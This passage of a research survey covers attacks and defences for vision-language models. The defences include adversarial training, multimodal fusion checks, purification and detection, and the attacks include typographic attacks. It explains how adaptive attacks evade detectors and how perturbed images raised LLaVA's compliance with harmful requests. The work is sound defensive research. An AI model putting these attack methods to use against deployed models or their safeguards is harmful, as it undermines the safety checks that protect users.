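Here $L$ is the model's usual loss for image-caption pairs, so the method needs captions but no category labels. In each training step, it first replaces one word to move the caption away from the picture, then takes two PGD steps to move the picture away from the altered caption. Co-Attack uses the same order. Choosing the word this way keeps each training step to about 9 seconds, compared with 461 if each word were chosen by its effect on the loss for the whole batch.

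The table shows how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first on Flickr30K. The joint attack is the Set-level Guidance Attack, with a budget of 2/255 for the image and one word for the caption.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA, adapted to captions | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
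| Images and text | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 37.5% |

Adversarial training on images alone (FARE) left CLIP less accurate when a word was changed than no adversarial training did. Part of the gap comes from FARE's lower accuracy on clean inputs, but FARE also lost more points to the text attack (23) than the undefended model did (17). Training on both images and text reduced the loss to 11 points. The comparison disadvantages FARE, which doesn't use the captions that the others learn from.

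Using all five captions of a picture made the Set-level Guidance Attack more effective, and Waseda and colleagues found that training on all five also makes models more robust. Most of their training used one caption per picture. A model trained this way learns to keep a perturbed bus photograph near "a red bus at a stop" but not necessarily near a caption about the people waiting. Adding the other four human captions raised accuracy under the joint attack from 36.4% to 45.6%, and clean accuracy by a point. Training on the same number of pairs with one caption per picture helped less, so the gain did not come from extra data alone.

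Captions written by another model helped less than human ones, bringing the figure to 40.3%. Generated pictures helped CLIP a little on Flickr30K, but pictures generated from captions alone lowered ALBEF's accuracy under attack on MSCOCO by six points, probably because they differed too much from real photographs. Training on both modalities with human captions raised ALBEF's accuracy on Flickr30K under the joint attack from 2.5% to 52.9%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.8%. On MSCOCO, BLIP's accuracy under attack rose from 1.2% to 35.6%, and its clean accuracy fell by two points.

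The text perturbations did not help with captioning, where the only input is a picture. Under attack, BLIP scored 74.4 with one caption per picture, below FARE's 77.8, and reached 83.6 only with the extra captions.

### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

FARE and Sim-CLIP (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) both train without labels and aim to preserve CLIP's embeddings. Sim-CLIP compares the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images by cosine similarity. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that preserving CLIP's embeddings limits robustness, and that developers should instead build the multimodal LLM around an encoder trained adversarially from the beginning.

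Building one for every candidate encoder would be expensive, so they devised a test for choosing among them. They freeze the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's image encoder $\phi_c$, and train only a matrix $W$ that converts the embeddings of one into those of the other:

$$L_{\text{align}}(W)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_j),\,W\phi_r(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of pictures in a batch. (The appendix gives a squared distance instead of the cosine.) The converted embeddings work with CLIP's text encoder, so Malik and colleagues can measure zero-shot accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255. An encoder passes if it is still accurate, which means that its features are both robust and easy to translate into CLIP's.

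Two very large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well after adversarial training on web-scale image-text data and then on ImageNet. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did poorly. The ranking held when Malik and colleagues built LLaVA models around three of the encoders. Under their stronger attack at 8/255, the average captioning score was 34.4 with AdvXL-G, 32.9 with AdvXL-H and 7.3 with an ImageNet-only encoder. However, three encoders are a small sample for judging how well the ranking predicts LLaVA's robustness. The ranking may also partly reflect AdvXL's shared history with CLIP, since AdvXL had the advantage of being trained with CLIP's own text encoder.

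The best results came from versions of AdvXL without the final ImageNet training. One of them, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP's encoder. In the table, the captioning scores are average CIDEr scores on two datasets, and the question scores are average accuracies on four. The strong attack tries several correct captions or answers in turn, then uses higher numerical precision to attack the pictures on which it has not yet succeeded. FARE and Sim-CLIP were trained with perturbations of up to 4/255.

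| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255 strong | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 | Questions, 8/255 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
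| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is better than FARE and Sim-CLIP in every column, including the clean ones. A larger version reached an average captioning score of 100.0 on clean images, almost the same as the original CLIP's, and 44.2 under the strong attack. So with enough adversarial training data, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is much milder than FARE's results suggested. Attacks that aimed for a chosen caption largely succeeded against FARE at 8/255, but AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed them.

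The last row adds adversarial training of the multimodal LLM. At each step of instruction tuning, three PGD steps find the perturbation that makes the correct reply least likely, and training then updates the connector and language model while the encoder stays frozen. The gains were useful on questions and small on captions. Training the encoder too lowered the captioning score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

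With the original CLIP encoder, the same procedure lowered the captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left robustness to the strong attack at zero. Plausibly, the language model learned to rely less on the frozen encoder's embeddings because they no longer described the attacked pictures.

Combining encoders did not solve the problem either, because an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one. A LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and the original CLIP captioned clean MSCOCO images as well as one with CLIP alone, but under attack at 8/255 it scored 10.9, compared with 75.6 for one with AdvXL-G alone.

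The argument about a ceiling is reasonable in principle. If some detail of CLIP's embedding depends on a fragile pattern in the pixels, FARE has to reproduce that detail on clean pictures and also keep it fixed when an attacker erases the pattern. An encoder trained from scratch can drop the detail. But these results are not a fair test of the argument, because the encoders differ in more than whether they had to match CLIP's embedding. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained at web scale, while FARE and Sim-CLIP were briefly fine-tuned on ImageNet. The ImageNet-only encoder did not have to match CLIP either, and it did worse than FARE under the strong attack. Malik and colleagues take its failure as evidence that scale is not enough without text, but it was neither large nor trained on web-scale data. A fairer test would give FARE's loss the same data and computation as AdvXL, and nobody seems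 to have run it.

The reasons for staying close to CLIP are largely practical. An organisation with a finished system built on CLIP can replace one file and keep everything else, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L requires retraining the connector and the language model. One FARE encoder also works in every system that uses the same CLIP, including zero-shot classifiers and search engines. Schlarmann and colleagues add that developers who have already fine-tuned the encoder can apply FARE to their own version. Researchers continue to develop defences that stay close to CLIP. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the original text encoder to limit how far each image's embedding may move.

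### Attacks outside the training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change it includes, and models trained this way are still vulnerable to larger perturbation budgets. AdvXLCLIP-L loses more than half of its captioning score under the strong attack at 8/255, and M-Attack, which fooled GPT-4o, uses 16/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that LLaVA with FARE complied with 13 of 40 harmful requests when the picture was unaltered, 15 at 16/255 and 23 at 64/255. With the original CLIP, it complied with 36 at 64/255. They warn that a better attack might reduce FARE's advantage. The training losses above also don't cover patches or written words.

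The defences for text don't carry over to most multimodal LLMs. LLaVA takes only the image encoder from CLIP, so it can't use a text encoder hardened by MMCoA or by multimodal adversarial training. Its language model processes the text instead, and neither FARE nor the adversarial instruction tuning of Malik and colleagues trains on perturbed text. Fu lists attacks on both modalities among the field's open problems.

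A native multimodal model has no separate encoder to replace, so its developer would have to train the whole network on perturbed inputs. Whether FARE can protect encoders for sound and video is also an open question. Schlarmann and colleagues note that its loss would work for any encoder that produces embeddings, but they trained and tested it only on still images.

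## Checking one modality against the other and screening inputs

Two studies came to opposite conclusions about whether a model with several inputs is harder to fool than a model with one, mainly because their models combined the inputs differently. Extra inputs could help because the ones the attacker leaves alone still carry the right answer. For example, if the camera image shows an empty road but the laser scanner detects a truck, the model could use the mismatch to discount the camera image.

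### Does a second modality protect a model?

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked models with three inputs, altering one input at a time. One model recognised actions in kitchen videos by joining features from images, motion and sound, then classifying the result. It named the right action in 30.2% of unaltered clips, but in 0.0% after ten steps of PGD on any one input. A model for driving combined a camera image with two depth maps. Attacking the camera image reduced its average precision for cars from 93.5 to 14.3, and attacking either depth map reduced it to below 4.

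Averaging the outputs of three separate models did not help, although two of the three were still right, because one large error can outweigh two correct scores. Suppose each model scores "truck" 4 points above "no truck", and an attack on the camera image changes its model's margin to −20. The average margin is then −4, so the combined prediction is "no truck". The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Changes computed on a single-input model left the combined models right in at most 0.5% of kitchen clips.

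Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, concluded that combining modalities makes models more resilient. Their models judged whether a patient was healthy from two chest X-rays and a written report. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. The second column is for a model given only the attacked input.

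| Attack | Attacked input alone | Joined features | Learned weighting of two predictions | Sum of two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| X-rays, 8/255 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| X-rays, 51/255 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| Synonyms in the report | 37.3 | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| X-rays (8/255) and synonyms | – | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

The report contains the radiologist's findings and impression, which often come close to stating the answer. A model that learns to weight its inputs can therefore rely mostly on the report. This would explain why the model with learned weights withstands even a very large change to the X-rays, yet does slightly worse than the text model alone when the attack is on the report. The model that sums the two predictions gives them equal weight, and its performance collapses much as that of Yang and colleagues' averaged models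 did.

So the medical results are weak evidence that a second modality protects a model in general. They show that a model is safe from changes to an input it hardly uses. The text attack was also obvious, since some of the "synonyms" turned the reports into nonsense, such as one saying that the lungs "are authorize".

### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that does compare the inputs. Each of the $k$ inputs has its own encoder, which produces features $z_i$. An additional network $o$ receives all the features and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that each input disagrees with the rest, and the last is the probability that none does. Its loss is

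$$L_{\text{odd}}=-\log o_{k+1}(z_1,\dots,z_k)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log o_i(z_1,\dots,z_i^{*},\dots,z_k)$$

where $z_i^{*}$ is the feature of input $i$ after an attack. The first term rewards the network for recognising clean inputs, and the second for naming the altered one.

The model also has $k+1$ small networks that combine features. Network $e_i$ leaves out input $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ uses everything. The probabilities decide how much each combination counts:

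$$z_{\text{output}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

If the odd-one-out network gives "camera" a probability of 0.9, the combination that uses only the two depth maps gets 90% of the weight. Training combines $L_{\text{odd}}$ with the usual loss for the task, on clean inputs and on inputs with one modality attacked. This is a form of adversarial training that leaves the encoders fixed, so it adjusted only 3.3% of the parameters in the driving model. The share is larger in the kitchen model, whose combining networks are larger than its encoders.

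The table compares this defence with ordinary joining of features. The last column gives results for a model trained without the attacked input, which are roughly what a perfect detector could achieve.

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary | Odd-one-out | Without the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, images | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
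| Kitchen actions, sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars, camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, laser depth map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth map | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Review sentiment, sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Review sentiment, video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Review sentiment, text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Performance on clean inputs rose slightly for kitchen actions and sentiment, and fell from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars. The attacks used full knowledge of the defended model, including the odd-one-out network, which makes these results more credible than most in this area. However, the attacks ran for only ten steps, and longer ones might do more damage.

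The defence works best when the inputs carry much the same information. The odd-one-out network was right 94 to 98% of the time in the driving task, where all three inputs show the same scene. It was right 67 to 89% of the time on the kitchen videos, where sound and images often carry different information, and it raised a false alarm on a third of the clean clips.

Defending a model with only two inputs is much harder. If a picture and a text disagree, the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which one the attacker changed. The network might still recognise traces of an attack in the features, but Yang and colleagues tested only models with three inputs. Ignoring the attacked input also leaves the model with only one. If it ignores the photograph of the red bus, it has to guess the answer to "What colour is the bus?", and if it ignores the question, it has nothing to answer.

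The defence also assumes that the attacker alters only one input. None of the $k+1$ outputs represents several altered inputs, and training never includes that case. An attacker who changes two of three inputs so that they agree could make the third look like the altered one, and the model would then discard the only input that was not tampered with. Yang and colleagues left such attacks to future work. The last row of the medical table gives some idea of the damage when both image and text change, although those changes were not coordinated.

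### What random sampling can guarantee

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve, even by altering every modality. From each input $i$, which has $n_i$ elements (such as pixels or video frames), their method randomly selects $k_i$ and gives the model only those. It takes 100 such samples and returns the model's most common answer.

If an attacker alters $r_i$ elements of each input, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

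$$q=\prod_i\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

These samples are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most a share $1-q$ of the votes from the winning answer, and add at most the same share to the runner-up. Leaving aside small rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

$$p_A-p_B>2(1-q)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two answers' shares of the vote before the attack. In practice the method estimates both from the samples and allows for sampling error.

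One test involved recognising emotions in 3.6-second clips, each with 108 video frames and 79,380 sound samples. The method kept 5 frames and 1,000 sound samples. If the attacker alters eight of each, $q$ is about 0.61 and the winner needs a lead of 78 percentage points. The correct answer had at least this lead in more than 40% of the test clips. An older method for single inputs, adapted to two, could not guarantee the correct answer for any clip.

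With ten altered elements of each kind, the required lead is about 93 points. At the confidence level Wang and colleagues chose, even a unanimous vote of 100 samples shows only that the winner's true share is above roughly 92%, so the guarantee no longer holds. More samples would help a little, but beyond 11 altered elements the required lead exceeds 100 points.

The guarantee holds however drastically the attacker changes those eight frames and eight sound samples, but eight sound samples last about a third of a millisecond. The guarantee does not cover an ordinary PGD attack, which changes every frame slightly. Each answer also takes 100 runs of the model.

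The other test was finding the road in a camera image and a depth map, so neither test involved text. Sampling suits inputs with many redundant elements, and the models had to be trained on sampled inputs. A five-word question would probably lose its meaning if most of its words were removed.

### Cleaning and counter-perturbing the image

A developer can also try to undo an attack on a picture before the model uses it, which is called purification. Older methods rebuild the pixels with a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) correct the picture's embedding instead. They argue that purification is easier where clean and attacked inputs are further apart, and they measure a difference several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space.

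The simpler version of CLIPure treats the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the unfinished caption "a photo of a." as a measure of how normal the picture is. It adjusts the embedding to raise that similarity, then classifies the result as usual. The method needs neither training nor a generative model. At a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, CLIPure reached 72.6% robust accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method. On 13 other datasets, it more than doubled the average robust accuracy of FARE, the retrained encoder from the previous section.

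Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, have the defender perturb the picture a second time. They noticed that an attacked picture's embedding moves unusually little when someone adds weak random noise $n$ to the pixels. They measure the movement as

$$\tau=\frac{\|E_i(x+n)-E_i(x)\|}{\|E_i(x)\|}$$

and call a low value "false stability". Their explanation is that PGD has already pushed the picture along the few directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise hardly points in those directions.

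If $\tau$ is below 0.2, the test-time counterattack (TTC) takes two PGD steps to move the embedding as far as possible from its current position, within a budget of 4/255. Otherwise it adds only the random noise. The defender doesn't know the right answer, so TTC assumes that moving away from the attacked embedding will help.

Averaged over 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. On ImageNet alone, clean accuracy fell by ten points. A much simpler defence, which combines results from nine flipped and cropped versions of the picture, reached 33.3% under attack without lowering clean accuracy, although its results varied more between runs.

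TTC also relies on a guess about how strong the attack is. At 4/255 it needed five steps to reach 20.6%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.0%. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (*ReACT-CLIP*, 2026) found that defences of this kind degrade sharply as attacks strengthen, because they apply a fixed amount of correction. Their method chooses the amount for each picture. To decide whether to correct at all, it makes slight spatial changes to the picture and checks how much the class probabilities vary. Attacked pictures vary more than clean ones in this test, but less in Xing and colleagues' test. The two findings are compatible, because this test shifts the picture's content while Xing and colleagues' test adds weak noise to its pixels.

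### Detecting attacks from the geometry of embeddings

Detection is less ambitious than purification, because the system only has to reject a suspicious input. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that clean embeddings in CLIP, ALBEF and similar models vary mainly along a few directions. Attacks tend to push an embedding out of the region where clean ones lie, so an attacked picture's embedding is usually further than an unaltered picture's from the embeddings of a random set of clean pictures.

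GeoDetect measures this in several ways. The simplest is the average distance from the picture's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean embeddings. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, at several layers of the model. The developer then uses examples of clean and attacked pictures to set a threshold or train a small classifier.

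The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a random attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC above 99% for every dataset and attack in the main tests. It did much worse when the attack on ALBEF targeted the fused embedding rather than the image embedding, with an AUC of 55% on Flickr30K. This is probably because the score uses only the image encoder's output.

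A detector with an excellent AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to catch 95% of image-only attacks, the nearest-neighbour score flagged 1.6% of clean pictures. If one upload in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 uploads the detector would flag 95 attacks and about 1,600 clean pictures, so only about one alarm in 18 would be real.

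### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that do not account for the defence. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker access to CLIP's weights but not to the counterattack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which improves the decision about when to intervene, tests TTC and two other defences in the same way. It justifies this setup as realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a particular service does to its inputs.

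That is a fair description of some attackers, particularly those who rely on transfer. But a defence that depends on secrecy becomes less useful once many services use it. Xing and colleagues concede that attacks designed for a test-time defence can get around it.

The difference matters when comparing defences. In Fu's table, TTC and similar methods beat the retrained encoders. COLA, which moves image embeddings back towards the texts for the candidate classes, does best, with an average robust accuracy of 46%. But an attacker who has a retrained encoder's weights has the whole defence, while the attacks on TTC didn't take its defence into account. The table therefore doesn't show that TTC is harder to defeat than a retrained encoder.

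An adaptive attacker adds the defence to the calculation. For a detector with suspicion score $s$, the attacker can maximise

$$L_{\text{adaptive}}=L_{\text{main}}-\zeta\,s(x+\delta)$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the original attack's objective and $\zeta$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran this attack against GeoDetect with $\zeta=0.1$. The attacker knew the model and the type of score but used a different batch of clean pictures from the detector. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30K for attacks on the image embedding.

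| Model | Nearest neighbours, ordinary attack | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

On ALBEF and TCL, the nearest-neighbour detector fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance. On one version of CLIP, attacked pictures got less suspicious LID scores than clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GeoDetect remains robust. That conclusion is defensible for LID on MSCOCO, where its AUC stayed between 84% and 95%, but not for the nearest-neighbour score. The AUC also doesn't measure how many of the pictures that escaped detection still fooled the model.

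Even LID's better results may overstate how well it detects adaptive attacks. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused embedding, LID's AUC was 74% for the ordinary attack and 90% for the adaptive one. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that is easier to detect is a sign of poor optimisation. Better-optimised adaptive attacks might lower LID's other AUCs too.

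Purification raises the same issue, as JPEG compression showed when it failed against adaptive illusions. The tests of CLIPure used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is more demanding than ten steps of PGD. The paper calls AutoAttack adaptive, but it was not designed to target CLIPure specifically.

### What researchers have tried on multimodal LLMs

*PDA* (2026), which proposes using text to defend against altered images, notes that researchers have mostly evaluated test-time defences on zero-shot classification with CLIP-style models. These defences also tend to need gradients or internal embeddings, which customers of closed models can't access. Some researchers have begun to try smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of an input. This is harder with free-form replies than with labels, because there is no simple way to take a vote.

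PIP, a 2024 detector built for large vision-language models, gives the model a question unrelated to the picture and looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report better results with GeoDetect and point out that PIP works only for question answering and only on some architectures. Their main tests, however, cover only image-text models.

TTC needs no labels, so it could in principle run on the image encoder inside LLaVA. It is uncertain whether this would improve LLaVA's replies, because even if the counterattack restored the right label, it might disturb details that the replies depend on.

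Checking the image against the text is harder still, because the text often doesn't describe the image. The question "What colour is the bus?" doesn't state a colour that an altered picture could contradict. A user may also ask "Is this a tram?" about a photograph of a bus, and a system that treated the mismatch as an attack would reject a legitimate question. The comparison makes more sense when the text is supposed to describe the picture, as in a captioned news photograph.

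Passing one picture through several encoders could create redundancy, but an attacker who changes the picture changes the input to all of them, and so is no longer limited to a single source. Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one also did little to protect LLaVA. Several cameras with overlapping views, or a video with its soundtrack, are closer to the conditions in which Yang and colleagues' defence worked.

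## Misleading words printed in the image

Someone who sticks a note saying "taxi" next to a clock can get CLIP to classify the clock as a taxi. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in 2021, and researchers now call it a typographic attack. The attacker needs a pen but no gradients, queries or copy of the model. Unlike a small pixel perturbation, the note is visible to anyone, although people are used to labels and may not find it suspicious. The attack also works on physical objects photographed from different angles. The same note can fool many models because they can all read text in images.

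### Why CLIP learned to read

The usual explanation is that captions often repeat words visible in the picture. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a count that found text in half the images in LAION-2B, a widely used training set. Suppose a training batch includes three red buses, one of which has "Hackney" both on its front and in its caption. An encoder can match this picture to its caption if it registers the letters, but shapes and colours alone would not distinguish it from the other two. Contrastive training therefore rewards reading wherever a caption repeats visible words. This can cause errors in zero-shot classification, because the word "taxi" written in an image matches the caption "a photo of a taxi" even when the image shows something else.

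*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the training data matters. Its benchmark has 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, covering 660 object labels and 206 words. A second version of each photograph has the word covered up, and a third has it printed digitally. The model chooses between two labels, the object and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the digital ones by 36. OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly. The accuracy of one fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

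Ten of the models had the same architecture but different training data. The one trained on unfiltered web data chose the right object 88.7% of the time despite the note. Another, trained only on pairs from that data whose image and caption an existing CLIP model rated as similar, scored 71.2%. Such a filter probably favours pictures whose writing repeats the caption. Some models trained on small datasets lost no accuracy to the notes, presumably because they had never learned to recognise written words. Encoders that cut the picture into smaller squares were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can distinguish letters better.

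### Is the image encoder at fault?

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, argue that CLIP's image encoder keeps information about both the object and the word, and that the error comes from the captions CLIP has to choose from. They noticed that LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, could tell the object and the writing apart in pictures that CLIP misclassified. So they gave CLIP more detailed captions. For a cat with "dog" written on it, these included a cat with the word "dog" on top and a dog with the word "dog" on top. On 500 ImageNet pictures, they report improvements of 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one.

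An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that mentioning the cat adds 0.05 to a caption's similarity to the picture, while matching the written word adds 0.07. "An image of a dog" then scores 0.02 higher than "an image of a cat". With the fuller captions, both options match the writing and gain 0.07, but only the correct one also gains 0.05 for the cat. The correct caption can therefore score higher without any change to the image embedding, although real embeddings don't add up so neatly. As a defence, the method requires whoever writes the options to know beforehand which word is in the picture.

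Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trace the error to particular attention heads. In a vision transformer, these are the units that collect information from the squares of the picture and add it to the embedding of the whole picture. To find the ones that collect writing, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ the score

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

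where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to square $t$ of picture $x$. The fraction is the share of the head's attention that falls on the writing. In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network. Information about the written word appeared in the embedding abruptly after these heads, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

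Hufe and colleagues then changed how much weight these heads gave to the picture. The more weight they gave it, the more likely the model was to choose the written word, so the heads do contribute to the error. Finally, the researchers switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of each model's heads. On 100 ImageNet categories with false labels printed on the pictures, one large CLIP model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, compared with 79.8% on unlabelled pictures. Across five model sizes, this recovered 60 to 73% of the accuracy lost to the labels, so the heads account for most of the effect.

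The two accounts are largely compatible. Hufe and colleagues explain how the word gets into the embedding, and Cheng and colleagues explain how the comparison with captions turns it into a wrong answer.

CLIP's image encoder never receives the captions, so its attention can't depend on them. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' claim that fuller captions redirect the encoder's attention towards the object. The heat maps they use as evidence show which parts of the picture contribute to its similarity with a given caption, and these can change with the caption even though the encoder processes the picture in the same way.

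### Defences and their costs

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, compared three defences on one CLIP model. Materzyńska and colleagues' learned projection is a matrix applied to the output of both encoders, trained to separate visual concepts from spelling. PAINT, by Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tunes the image encoder on pictures with false labels and then mixes the new weights with the old:

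$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Azuma and Matsui set $\alpha$ to 0.35, so the result stays closer to the original model.

Defense-Prefix changes neither the image encoder nor the text encoder. It inserts an invented word before the category name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog", and trains only that word's embedding. One part of the loss rewards correct classification of pictures with misleading words printed in them, and the other penalises any change in the results on clean pictures. Without the second part, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 55.4%.

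| Defence | Clean pictures | Digitally added labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. PAINT works better on digitally added labels, which resemble its training pictures, than on photographs of real ones. It also changes the image encoder, so the operator of an image search engine would have to recompute every stored embedding. Defense-Prefix avoids this, and it worked without further training in an object detector derived from CLIP. When the detector received the correct boxes, its average precision on falsely labelled objects rose from 25.0 to 41.0, still far below the 65.5 it reached on unlabelled ones. These gains support Cheng and colleagues' account, since a change to the text alone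 could not recover the right answer if the image embedding had lost the object.

Dyslexify removes attention heads, which needs no gradient-based training and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on the 100 ImageNet categories. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Defense-Prefix on a larger CLIP model, using three sets of real labels. Dyslexify did better on two, including the largest (71.0% against 62.2%), but much worse on the third (60.6% against 82.8%).

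*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) works with finer units than attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at a time. Some features respond to pictures with writing on them, and suppressing these makes the model less likely to choose the written word. Joseph and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences, with the best results in the middle layers. However, each layer treated this way needs its own trained autoencoder, and the autoencoder only approximates the layer's output, so other information may be lost along with the writing.

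In Hufe and colleagues' own tests, a much simpler defence beat Dyslexify by running a text detector on each picture and blurring any text it found. On pictures with false labels, this defence was 2 to 11 points more accurate than Dyslexify at all five model sizes, and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. However, running the detector on every picture adds computation. The labels were in standard printed fonts, and handwriting may be harder to detect.

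Switching off the heads makes models worse at reading. It lowered accuracy on a standard word-recognition test by 8 to 30 points, and one model fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Such a model would be a poor choice for finding the route number on the red bus or moderating images with offensive text. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly falls, because recognising its objects rarely requires reading.

Some uses of CLIP depend little on its ability to read text. Hufe and colleagues tested a version that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, false labels printed in the images cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing attention heads brought it back to 81.4%. Accuracy on images without these labels rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. A dermatologist therefore loses very little by removing the heads, while someone who needs to search scanned documents would lose more.

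### Multimodal LLMs

Users often want a multimodal LLM to read signs, menus and screenshots, so a defence that stops it from reading is rarely acceptable. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of these models the same photographs and asked them to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Word covered up | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
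| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

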